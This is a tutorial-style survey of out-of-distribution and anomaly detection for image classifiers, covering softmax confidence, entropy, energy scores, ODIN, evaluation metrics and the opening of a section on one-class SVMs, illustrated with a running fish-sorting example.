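# Classical anomaly detectors and neural uncertainty scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

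## Unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are measured

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might sort photographs from a fishing boat into cod, haddock and pollock, with no class for mackerel or for "something else". Given a photograph of a mackerel, it still answers cod, haddock or pollock, and the answer may look exactly like a correct one. Detecting unfamiliar inputs means computing a second signal that flags the mackerel so that a person can look at it. The signal may come from the classifier's own output, or from a separate detector fitted to pictures of the three familiar species.

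The case is realistic. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) mention biologists who want to recognise a single species of fish and must account for every other object that could appear. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) deals with classifiers that must identify known plankton and reject the rest.

An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data. Another cod on the same deck, under the same camera, would be one. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift: semantic shift, where the class is new, as with the mackerel, and covariate shift, where a known class appears in a different form, such as a pencil sketch of a cod. Most OOD research aims to reject inputs only for semantic shift, because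 a good classifier should still label the sketched cod correctly. In medical imaging, however, a hospital may prefer a model that rejects anything unlike its training scans, whatever the class.

Some OOD inputs are harder to spot than others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *OpenOOD*, a benchmark that runs more than 30 methods in one codebase. They call a test set near-OOD if only its classes are new and far-OOD if its pictures also look plainly different, so the mackerel is near-OOD and a frame of pure camera noise is far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, their near-OOD sets are two other collections of everyday objects, and their far-OOD sets include handwritten digits and textures. They removed 1,207 images from one near-OOD set because the pictures showed CIFAR-10 classes. Whether a test set is near or far depends on the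 training data. Greyscale pictures of clothing count as near-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits but far-OOD for one trained on CIFAR-10.

### Three tasks with overlapping names

Researchers have studied the problem under several names, and the names carry different assumptions about what the designer has to hand.

| Task | Labels on the familiar data | Examples of the unfamiliar in training | Required answer |
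| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly detection | None; all familiar data form one group | None or a few, possibly mixed in unmarked | Normal or abnormal |
| Open-set recognition | A class for every example | None | One of the known classes, or "unknown" |
| OOD detection | Usually a class for every example | None, or a borrowed set of outliers | One of the known classes, or a flag |

Anomaly detection is the oldest of the three and needs the fewest labels. A standard test, MVTec-AD, has 3,629 defect-free product images for training and validation across 15 categories, and 1,725 test images, some of them with defects. Even a scratch on a bottle counts as an anomaly, so covariate shift matters here, though it mostly doesn't elsewhere. The surveys differ on how clean the training data must be. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei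 and colleagues, 2021) treats the fact that the training set may contain some abnormal samples as the distinguishing feature of anomaly detection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues call that situation outlier detection, in which all the data arrive at once and the task is to find the abnormal samples.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are harder to tell apart. Both start from a labelled training set and aim to detect new classes without reducing accuracy on the old ones. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and holding out the other four until the test. OOD researchers usually train on the whole dataset and use other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs. They also accept methods that train on outliers taken from elsewhere, which open-set researchers discourage. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024)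 adds that the OOD sets tend to lie further from the training data. This matters in practice because a high score against unrelated pictures may only mean that the detector has picked up a change of style. *OpenOOD* reports that the gap is narrowing as more work uses near-OOD tests.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) criticizes this and proposes that, for a model of horses, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Many papers would call both OOD.

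### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier can be wrong about an input because the input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that may decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call refusals for these two reasons ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

An invented example with one measurement shows both ambiguity and novelty. Suppose, ignoring pollock, that cod fall between −6 and 6 on an index of body shape, with an average of 0, while haddock fall between 4 and 16, with an average of 10. The classifier puts its border at 5. A fish that measures 5 is ambiguous because both species occur at that value. A fish that measures 40 is unambiguous relative to the border, since it lies deep on the haddock side, but it is novel because it is 24 units above the highest haddock value in the training data.

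*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) formally defines the first notion: an input x is truly ambiguous if the probability P(c | x) is above zero for more than one class c. The ambiguity belongs to the data, so even a perfect expert who had only this measurement couldn't be sure of the class. More training fish won't change that, though more from around 40 would help a great deal with the second problem. The literature on uncertainty draws roughly this contrast between aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) follows earlier work in tying ambiguity to aleatoric uncertainty and outliers to epistemic uncertainty. The match is loose because Hendrickx and colleagues also count as ambiguity the errors of a model that is too simple for the true border, such as a straight line where the classes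 meet along a curve, and a more flexible model could remove those errors.

A detector for one kind of doubt may be useless for the other. One that measures closeness to the border flags the fish at 5 and passes the fish at 40, while one that measures distance from the training data does the reverse. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) makes the same point about the older practice of rejecting low-confidence inputs, which still rests on the assumption that every input belongs to some known class and only guards against mistaking one known class for another.

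The two kinds can also coincide. Suppose mackerel measure about 5 on the index, where both cod and haddock also occur. A border-based detector then flags the mackerel, though for the wrong reason, and a distance-based one misses them. A second measurement, such as colour, might separate the mackerel from both. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that adding a feature generally reduces ambiguity by separating overlapping classes, but leaves more room for novelty because more of the enlarged space is empty of data.

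### From input to alarm

Nearly all detectors follow the same steps. The system converts an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and uses a formula to compute an unfamiliarity score from it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Many papers instead score familiarity and raise an alarm when the score falls below a threshold, which is equivalent.

With a neural network in the system, the detector can take its representation from four places. The first is the raw input, which for a CIFAR-10 image means 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Further along are the penultimate features, the vector that the network computes just before its class scores. Then come the logits, the raw class scores themselves, three of them for the fish classifier. Last is the softmax vector, which turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

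p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and it converts logits of 12, 11 and 10 into the same probabilities. It therefore discards any information about familiarity contained in the overall level of the logits. The earlier step from thousands of pixels to three logits discards far more. Because each representation keeps different information, the same formula can give quite different results on each. The usual baseline uses the softmax vector, mainly because every classifier already produces one.

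The information a detector uses also limits the kinds of uncertainty it can detect. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejectors that work independently of the classifier from those that use its output. An independent rejector compares the input with the training data but has no information about the boundary between classes, so designers typically use it only to detect novelty. A rejector that uses the classifier's output can respond to ambiguity, but it is only as good as the classifier's confidence measure.

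### Open space

The fish at 40 lies in what Scheirer and colleagues call open space, the region far from all known data. They argue that nobody has a good basis for assigning a known label anywhere in this region, but ordinary classifiers assign one anyway. A linear support vector machine, for example, separates two classes by the widest possible gap, using a plane that divides the whole space into two infinite halves. The wide gap helps prevent confusion between the two classes, but it doesn't stop the classifier from labeling points in open space.

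To measure the exposure, Scheirer and colleagues take a recognition function f that equals 1 wherever the system claims the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. They draw a large ball S around the positive training examples and the open space O that f claims, and define open space risk as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The risk is the share of the region a rule assigns to a class that lies in open space. If S runs from −100 to 100 and everything outside the range of the training haddock counts as open, the rule "haddock if above 5" labels 95 units as haddock. The 84 units above 16 are open, so the risk is 0.88. Widening S to run from −1,000 to 1,000 raises the risk to 0.99. The rule "haddock if between 5 and 18" labels 13 units as haddock, 2 of which are open, so its risk stays at 0.15 however large S becomes.

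A detector can get low open space risk by accepting almost nothing beyond the training points, but it then rejects most of the haddock. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising the sum of open space risk and a weighted term for errors on the training data. They present this formula as one of several possibilities. It doesn't fix how far from the data open space begins, so each detector has to set that distance through a radius, a kernel width or a number of neighbours. The definition does provide a clear test for any detector, which is whether the region it accepts is bounded.

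### AUROC and FPR95

Comparing detectors requires a test set with both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and a metric that summarizes each detector's scores in one number. The most common metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs falsely flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar input.

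Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and two OOD inputs score 2.5 and 4. Of the six possible pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input, the OOD input scores higher in all but one, the pair with scores 3 and 2.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. With only three familiar scores, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 3. The detector then accepts the OOD input that scores 2.5 and rejects the one that scores 4, which gives an FPR95 of 0.50.

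Two incompatible definitions of FPR95 are in use. *OpenOOD* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) use the one just given. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), a study of visual anomaly detection, instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of the anomalies and measures the share of normal items that get flagged. On the five scores above, catching both OOD inputs means flagging everything from 2.5 upward, including one of the three familiar inputs, so this version gives 0.33. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports the share of OOD inputs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is one minus FPR95 under the first definition. The AUROC avoids this ambiguity because swapping the roles of the two groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

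Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95. If detector A scores 90% of the OOD inputs above every familiar input and the other 10% below every one, its AUROC is 0.90 and its FPR95 is 0.10. If detector B scores all OOD inputs above 90% of the familiar inputs and below the remaining 10%, its AUROC is also 0.90. But its FPR95 is 1.00, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs lies above every OOD score, so B accepts every OOD input.

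### Why rare events spoil good scores

Neither number depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of them and falsely flags 5% of the rest raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900). About 85% of its alarms are false, even though its AUROC is high by the usual standard, at about 0.98 if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. For true alarms to outnumber false ones at the same catch rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.91% of familiar inputs.

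With 5,000 unfamiliar inputs among the 10,000, the same detector would raise 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones. Benchmarks often have a similar share of unfamiliar inputs, or a larger one. *OpenOOD* pairs the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with about 35,000 pictures of scenes, among other unfamiliar inputs. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, and recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are true. That area depends on how rare the unfamiliar inputs are, so a value from a balanced benchmark won't hold on a fishing boat where one fish in a hundred is unfamiliar.

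### Setting the threshold from familiar data

A working system needs a single threshold. Its designers seldom have a fair sample of what will go wrong, but they can set the threshold using only familiar inputs. They score, say, 1,000 in-distribution inputs that were not used in training and put the threshold at the 950th lowest score. About 5% of future familiar inputs will then raise an alarm. Because of sampling error, the true rate will typically be within a percentage point or so of 5% with 1,000 inputs, but can easily be off by two points with 100. The inputs must be fresh because a model often fits its training data more closely than new data of the same kind, so a threshold based on training scores would be too low.

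The procedure controls false alarms but does not determine the catch rate. Moving the threshold to the 990th score would cut the 495 false alarms in the example to about 99, but the detector would also miss an unknown number of additional mackerel. Estimating that number requires OOD examples, and the result holds only for OOD inputs like those. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, derives the threshold for its own FPR95 from the anomalous scores, which is possible because the anomalies in the test are known. It also finds cases where a detector ranks normal and anomalous scores well, but its score does not cross the calibrated threshold soon enough.

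The 5% alarm rate also depends on familiar inputs staying the same. If the crew fits a new lamp above the deck, pictures of cod may all score higher, even though cod are still familiar. The alarm rate would then stay above 5% until someone collects new pictures and resets the threshold.

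## Softmax confidence and entropy

The unfamiliarity score that takes the least compute is the classifier's own top softmax probability, which requires no second model. If a fish classifier trained on cod but not mackerel tends to give mackerel a lower top probability, flagging inputs below a threshold will catch some of the mackerel.

### From logits to MSP and entropy

For K classes with softmax probabilities p_1 to p_K, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class:

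MSP = max_c p_c

A low MSP indicates an unfamiliar input, so the unfamiliarity score is 1 − MSP. The entropy score uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the first section's logits of 2, 1 and 0, the MSP is 0.67 and the entropy is 0.83 nats out of a possible 1.10.

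With two classes, the second probability is always 1 − MSP, so the MSP alone determines the entropy. As the MSP rises from 0.5 to 1, the entropy falls steadily from 0.69 nats to 0. The two scores therefore rank every set of inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95.

With three classes, maximum softmax probability (MSP) and entropy can rank inputs differently. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) share an MSP of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats. The two scores can even give opposite orders. An input with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is more familiar than one with (0.5, 0.5, 0) by MSP, but less familiar by entropy, because its entropy is 0.95 nats. Compared with MSP, entropy therefore ranks an input as more familiar when the classifier is split between two classes but rules out the third, as with a fish that could be cod or haddock but is certainly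 not pollock.

On ordinary networks, the choice between maximum softmax probability (MSP) and entropy seems to matter little. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, also tried the score log K − H, where K is the number of classes and H is the entropy, and found that its results correlated highly with those of MSP. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prefer entropy because it uses every output, but they pair it with a different training loss, which computes softmax from distances and keeps entropies high. They argue that standard training pushes nearly all entropies low.

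### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a simple standard for later methods to beat. They trained ordinary classifiers on images, text and speech, and checked whether MSP was lower on inputs from elsewhere. Their image networks were a small three-layer network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a larger residual network for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative, CIFAR-100. Some of their results:

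| Trained on | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on the OOD inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | Characters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Posts from 15 newsgroups | Posts from 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Word classes in newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 0.81 |
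| Word classes in newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The noise row shows how softmax confidence can be badly wrong as a probability and still help detect unfamiliar inputs. The digit classifier's average confidence on pure noise was 91%, yet the AUROC was 0.90, because AUROC depends only on the ranking and most real digits scored higher still. A threshold set from the scores of familiar digits would therefore work much better than an intuitive value such as 0.5, which would miss most of the noise.

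Most of the image tests were also easy, since scenes and noise differ from the training images in more than their class. In the text tests, two of the datasets closer to the training data, the held-out newsgroups and the weblogs, gave the lowest figures in the table. Closeness doesn't fully explain these low figures, because the same score separated held-out subjects from familiar ones in Reuters news stories with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95.

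Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP to find the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. This is useful if a person will review every doubtful case, but an alarm could come from either a new species or a badly lit photo of a familiar one, such as cod.

### The maximum logit and the energy score

The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities because a constant b added to every logit cancels in the softmax formula:

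exp(z_c + b) / Σ_j exp(z_j + b) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

MSP and entropy are therefore the same for both, even if the higher values reflect much stronger evidence that the picture shows one of the known fish. Two other scores keep this information. One is the maximum logit, which is 2 in the first case and 12 in the second, with a low value indicating an unfamiliar input. The other is the energy, which Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, defines as

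E = −T log Σ_c exp(z_c / T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. A high energy indicates an unfamiliar input. The two sets of logits have energies of −2.41 and −12.41. At T = 1 the energy always lies within log K of the negative maximum logit, so the two scores tend to agree. The logarithm of the MSP is exactly the maximum logit plus the energy, and in that sum the common constant cancels.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) points out that the standard training loss does not depend on the constant shared by all the logits either, so the loss does not constrain it. In their networks, small starting weights and a penalty on large weights kept the sum of each feature's weights across the classes close to zero. The average logit therefore hardly varied from input to input, and softmax lost little information by ignoring the constant.

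The maximum logit can still be more informative than the MSP, because the MSP depends on the gaps between the classes' logits. For example, a classifier might give one fish logits of 6 for cod, 6 for haddock and −12 for pollock, and a second fish logits of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Both sets average zero. The first fish strongly resembles two known species and the second resembles none, yet their MSPs are 0.50 and 0.51, while their maximum logits are 6 and 0.5.

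The maximum logit usually performs better than MSP, but seldom by much. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommended it as the standard score for open-set recognition. On CIFAR-10, with six classes known and four unknown, replacing MSP with the maximum logit raised the AUROC of a well-trained classifier from 0.901 to 0.936. On TinyImageNet, which is harder and had 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the AUROC rose only from 0.827 to 0.830. Dietterich and Guyer found gains of between 0.005 and 0.033 in five comparisons. In one of Vaze and colleagues' tests, MSP scored slightly higher, 0.514 against 0.507, on a measure that also counts whether accepted images get the right label. This is consistent with MSP penalising inputs that lie between two classes, where wrong labels are common.

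### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before softmax:

p_c(T) = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing the predicted class. With two classes it can't change the ranking of inputs either, because the MSP rises with the gap between the two logits whatever T is. With three or more it can. For the two fish above, raising T from 1 to 10 changes the MSPs from 0.50 and 0.51 to 0.46 and 0.35, so the fish that resembles nothing now looks less familiar, as it should. At very high temperatures the MSP is approximately

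1/K + (z_max − z_mean) / (K T)

and the ranking depends only on how far the top logit exceeds the average one. If the average is about the same for every input, a high temperature turns MSP into the maximum logit by another route.

ODIN, short for out-of-distribution detector for neural networks, combines a high temperature with a small change to the input. It computes how each pixel affects the MSP, and then moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises it:

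x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log MSP_T(x))

The score is the MSP of the altered image x′. Altering the image helps only if it raises the MSP of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, describe this larger increase for familiar images as the purpose of the step. They found that ODIN beat plain MSP on ImageNet but not consistently on photographs of places. Dietterich and Guyer didn't observe the larger increase in their experiments and note that ODIN's inventors offered no direct evidence for it.

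ODIN is also at least three times slower than ordinary classification, by Macêdo and colleagues' estimate, because each input needs a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass. It also requires choosing T and ε. Macêdo and colleagues object that the original procedure tunes them on OOD samples, which makes the results look better than they would be on unforeseen kinds of input. Roady and colleagues tuned on random noise instead of their test sets.

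### Ensemble entropy

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The entropy of their average softmax vector reflects both the uncertainty of each network and the disagreement between them. Suppose one network gives a fish probabilities of 0.95 for cod and 0.05 for haddock, and a second network gives the reverse. Each vector has an entropy of 0.20 nats, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69. The extra 0.49 nats come from the disagreement. If both networks had output (0.5, 0.5), the entropy of the average would also be 0.69, but with no disagreement. Some detectors therefore use only the extra part, to separate novelty from ambiguity.

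Ensembling fails if all the networks make the same confident mistake. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from ensembles whose members learn similar features. In one test by Vaze and colleagues that used logits instead of entropy, going from one network to five raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.830 to 0.840.

### Confidence far from the training data

A deeper problem is that softmax confidence can be very high far from the training data, as the invented fish from the first section shows. Suppose a classifier uses only the body-shape index x, and its logit for haddock exceeds its logit for cod by 0.5(x − 5). The MSP is 0.5 at the border, x = 5, and 0.92 for an average haddock, at x = 10. For the invented fish, at x = 40, far beyond any haddock in the training data, the MSP is more than 0.9999999. Confidence always rises with distance from the border because the classifier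 has no term that lowers it far from the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from these units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

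Now take almost any input x and scale it up by a growing factor α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the point αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for the region. One class, say m, has the steepest slope, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. The MSP is

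MSP(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp(α⟨v_k − v_m, x⟩ + a_k − a_m))

Every exponent goes to minus infinity, so the MSP goes to 1 and the entropy to 0. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition.

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature T only delays this, because the gap between them still grows without limit. ODIN's extra step moves the input towards even higher confidence. The maximum logit and the energy have the same weakness in networks like Dietterich and Guyer's. If each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes, the logits' slopes also sum to zero, so the largest slope is positive and the maximum logit grows without limit. A network of radial basis functions can avoid the problem. Its units respond less the further an input lies from stored points, and Hein and colleagues prove that it gives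 nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they measured how much they had to scale up random noise images before an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, which usually took the images outside the valid range. When they forced the pixels back into range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got more than 95% confidence, depending on the training set. Networks can therefore assign high confidence to meaningless images with valid pixel values, at least when someone deliberately searches for such images.

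### Where unknown images land

MSP has a high open space risk, as Scheirer and colleagues define it, because the region it accepts is unbounded. Roady and colleagues questioned how much this matters in practice. They trained a small network on MNIST with only two penultimate features so that they could plot the whole feature space, and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the training digits. Pictures of clothing, used as unknowns, seldom landed in the unbounded parts of the region MSP accepts. They clustered around the origin, so a detector's success depended mainly on where its boundary lay there.

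Vaze and colleagues found a similar pattern with 128 features and photographs. During training on six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of the known classes grew much longer than those of the four unknown ones. They attribute this to the training loss. Longer features widen the gaps between logits, which lowers the loss on correctly classified images but can greatly raise it on misclassified ones. Training therefore keeps the features of images that the network may get wrong near the origin, and the features of new classes tend to end up there too. If the network's last layer has no constant terms, features near the origin give logits near zero and therefore nearly equal probabilities.

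These observations are consistent with the theorem because distance in pixel space differs from distance in feature space. A picture of a shoe may be far from every digit in pixels and still produce a short feature vector. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary MNIST classifier gave clothing an average confidence of 65%, against 99% for digits, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97. When they searched near noise images for the version with the highest confidence, the average confidence rose to 100% and the AUROC fell to 0.03, which means that almost every such image received higher confidence than a typical digit. The unbounded regions are thus a serious weakness against an adversary or a faulty sensor that produces extreme values, and a smaller one against ordinary photographs.

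### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer propose the familiarity hypothesis to explain why unknown images produce short feature vectors. A network learns features that respond to patterns useful for telling its training classes apart, and the logit of each class is a weighted sum of those features. An image of a new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer features respond and the top logit drops. On this account, the score works because familiar features are missing, and the network may have no feature for what is new about the object.

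In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about 10 features responded above a fixed level to images of known classes, compared with about 6 for images of new classes. A closer test used a classifier trained on eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes, birds and dogs, and showed it seven new kinds, such as cats and buses. Blurring the main object in each familiar picture and recording which features changed identified the features that depended on the object. In the new image with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the predicted class accounted for 6.23 of the total drop of 7.53, about 83%. Across 857 new images, the same type of feature explained virtually all the variation in the score.

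That experiment is the best evidence for the hypothesis because it measures the proposed cause directly. It also showed that these features contributed more in the new images that scored as most familiar than they do on average in pictures of the known class. The score therefore fails on a cat that activates enough dog features, because the dog logit is high and no "cat" feature exists to lower it.

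If the hypothesis is right, the detector should also raise a false alarm when an obstacle hides most of a familiar object, because the object's features go missing. Dietterich and Guyer imitated this by blurring the objects in the familiar test images, and the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The test is imperfect because the blurred patch is itself something new in the picture. The detector should also miss an unknown object photographed beside a known one. If cod is a known class and mackerel isn't, a photograph of both still contains all the cod features, so the maximum logit stays high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

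Richer features should make unknown classes easier to detect, and Dietterich and Guyer found this in an experiment on CIFAR-100. They treated 10 classes as known and 10 as unknown, then trained one network on only the known classes and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. They scored inputs to both networks by the maximum logit over the 10 known classes. The AUROC was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second.

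*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) examines how classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, respond to microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. The classifiers spread each kind of picture over many unrelated labels, and their internal responses varied much more within each kind than within a familiar class. These results are compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, but the study also stresses that the networks may still extract useful visual features from such images. The features may be present but lack a consistent pattern, a possibility that the hypothesis in its simplest form doesn't cover.

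### Dependence on the classifier

If the score depends on learned features, a better classifier should also be a better detector. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones, across three training methods and the usual small benchmarks. Part of this correlation comes from differences between the datasets, since digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unfamiliar digits. Their results within a single dataset are more convincing. On TinyImageNet, longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and other standard improvements raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.696 to 0.830.

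Many papers reported large gains over an MSP baseline of 0.577 on TinyImageNet, but that figure came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. With 100 passes, Vaze and colleagues got 0.689 from the same score. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from comparing new methods with a poorly trained classifier. Roady and colleagues likewise found that scores based on the output did worse when the classifier was less accurate.

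The link is weaker across different kinds of network than within one family, where the correlation on ImageNet was almost perfect. Across different kinds, it was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Vaze and colleagues' theoretical argument is also incomplete. They argue that more accurate networks tend to have more trustworthy probabilities, but having trustworthy probabilities on inputs from the training distribution doesn't guarantee having them on new classes.

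In a 2026 counterexample, Shah took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. Its accuracy, averaged over the five classes, was 93%. Yet the AUROC of MSP was 0.48 against cars, 0.78 against textures and 0.42 against flowers, which is worse than chance for cars and flowers. The energy score gave 0.52, 0.78 and 0.40. It keeps the level of the logits, but that doesn't help if cars produce logits as high as those of leaves.

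Shah then replaced the softmax output with a separate yes-or-no output for each class and retrained the network, still without any OOD examples. Accuracy barely changed, at 94%, but the AUROCs rose to 0.75, 0.84 and 0.79. Two classifiers of nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly as detectors. This is one network on one narrow task, and it doesn't overturn the trend that Vaze and colleagues found, but it shows that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't replace testing on unfamiliar inputs. A version trained with 1,600 outlier images to give outliers high energy reached AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.95 on all three sets, with an accuracy of 92%.

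### Lookalikes and ambiguous familiar inputs

Unknown classes that resemble known ones are hard to detect even with a good classifier. Vaze and colleagues trained a network to recognise 100 bird species with 86% accuracy and tested it on other species. They grouped these by how many features, such as bill shape and breast colour, each shared with a known bird. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.88 on the less similar species and 0.79 on the more similar ones. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 0.72 on CIFAR-100, meaning that it accepted 72% of the unfamiliar pictures at the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

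Training a network on noise doesn't make MSP reliable for other unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, including the most misleading versions they could find near each one. MSP's AUROC for detecting such noise rose from 0.035 to 0.999, but its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852. The network had learned to recognise noise, which is little help in detecting real objects from new classes.

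Most false alarms come from familiar inputs that are ambiguous. In the fish example, an alarm for any MSP below 0.6 flags every fish between about 4.2 and 5.8 on the body-shape index, all of which may be ordinary cod and haddock. If the boat moves to waters where more of the catch falls in that range, the number of alarms rises even when the catch includes no new species.

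## One-class SVMs

A fish can get a high softmax score even if it lies far from all the training data. A separate detector can ignore the classes and describe only where the familiar data lie. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) introduced a classic example, the one-class support vector machine (SVM). The method looks for a simple region of the input space such that a new point from the training distribution has at most a preset probability of falling outside it.

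### Separating the data from the origin

An ordinary SVM places a plane between two classes so that the gap between them is as wide as possible. A one-class SVM has data from only one class, so it separates that data from the origin by the widest gap instead. This would make little sense with the raw measurements, since cod, for example, lie on both sides of zero on the body-shape index. The method therefore maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in another space, chosen so that all the data lie on one side of the origin.

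A kernel does this implicitly. It is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y), so nobody has to compute Φ itself. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

The kernel k equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on γ. Since k(x, x) = 1, every mapped point lies one unit from the origin. Since k is always positive, the directions of any two mapped points differ by less than 90 degrees. The mapped data therefore occupy a patch on one side of a sphere, and a plane can always separate this patch from the origin.

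For n training points, the method solves this problem, known as the primal:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ_i ξ_i

subject to ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i

The vector w is perpendicular to the plane, which lies at a distance m = ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. Without slack, the objective is ½‖w‖² − m‖w‖. For a given m, its lowest value is −½m², so minimising it pushes the plane as far from the origin as the data allow. The slack ξ_i lets point i fall on the origin's side of the plane, with a penalty set by ν, a number between 0 and 1.

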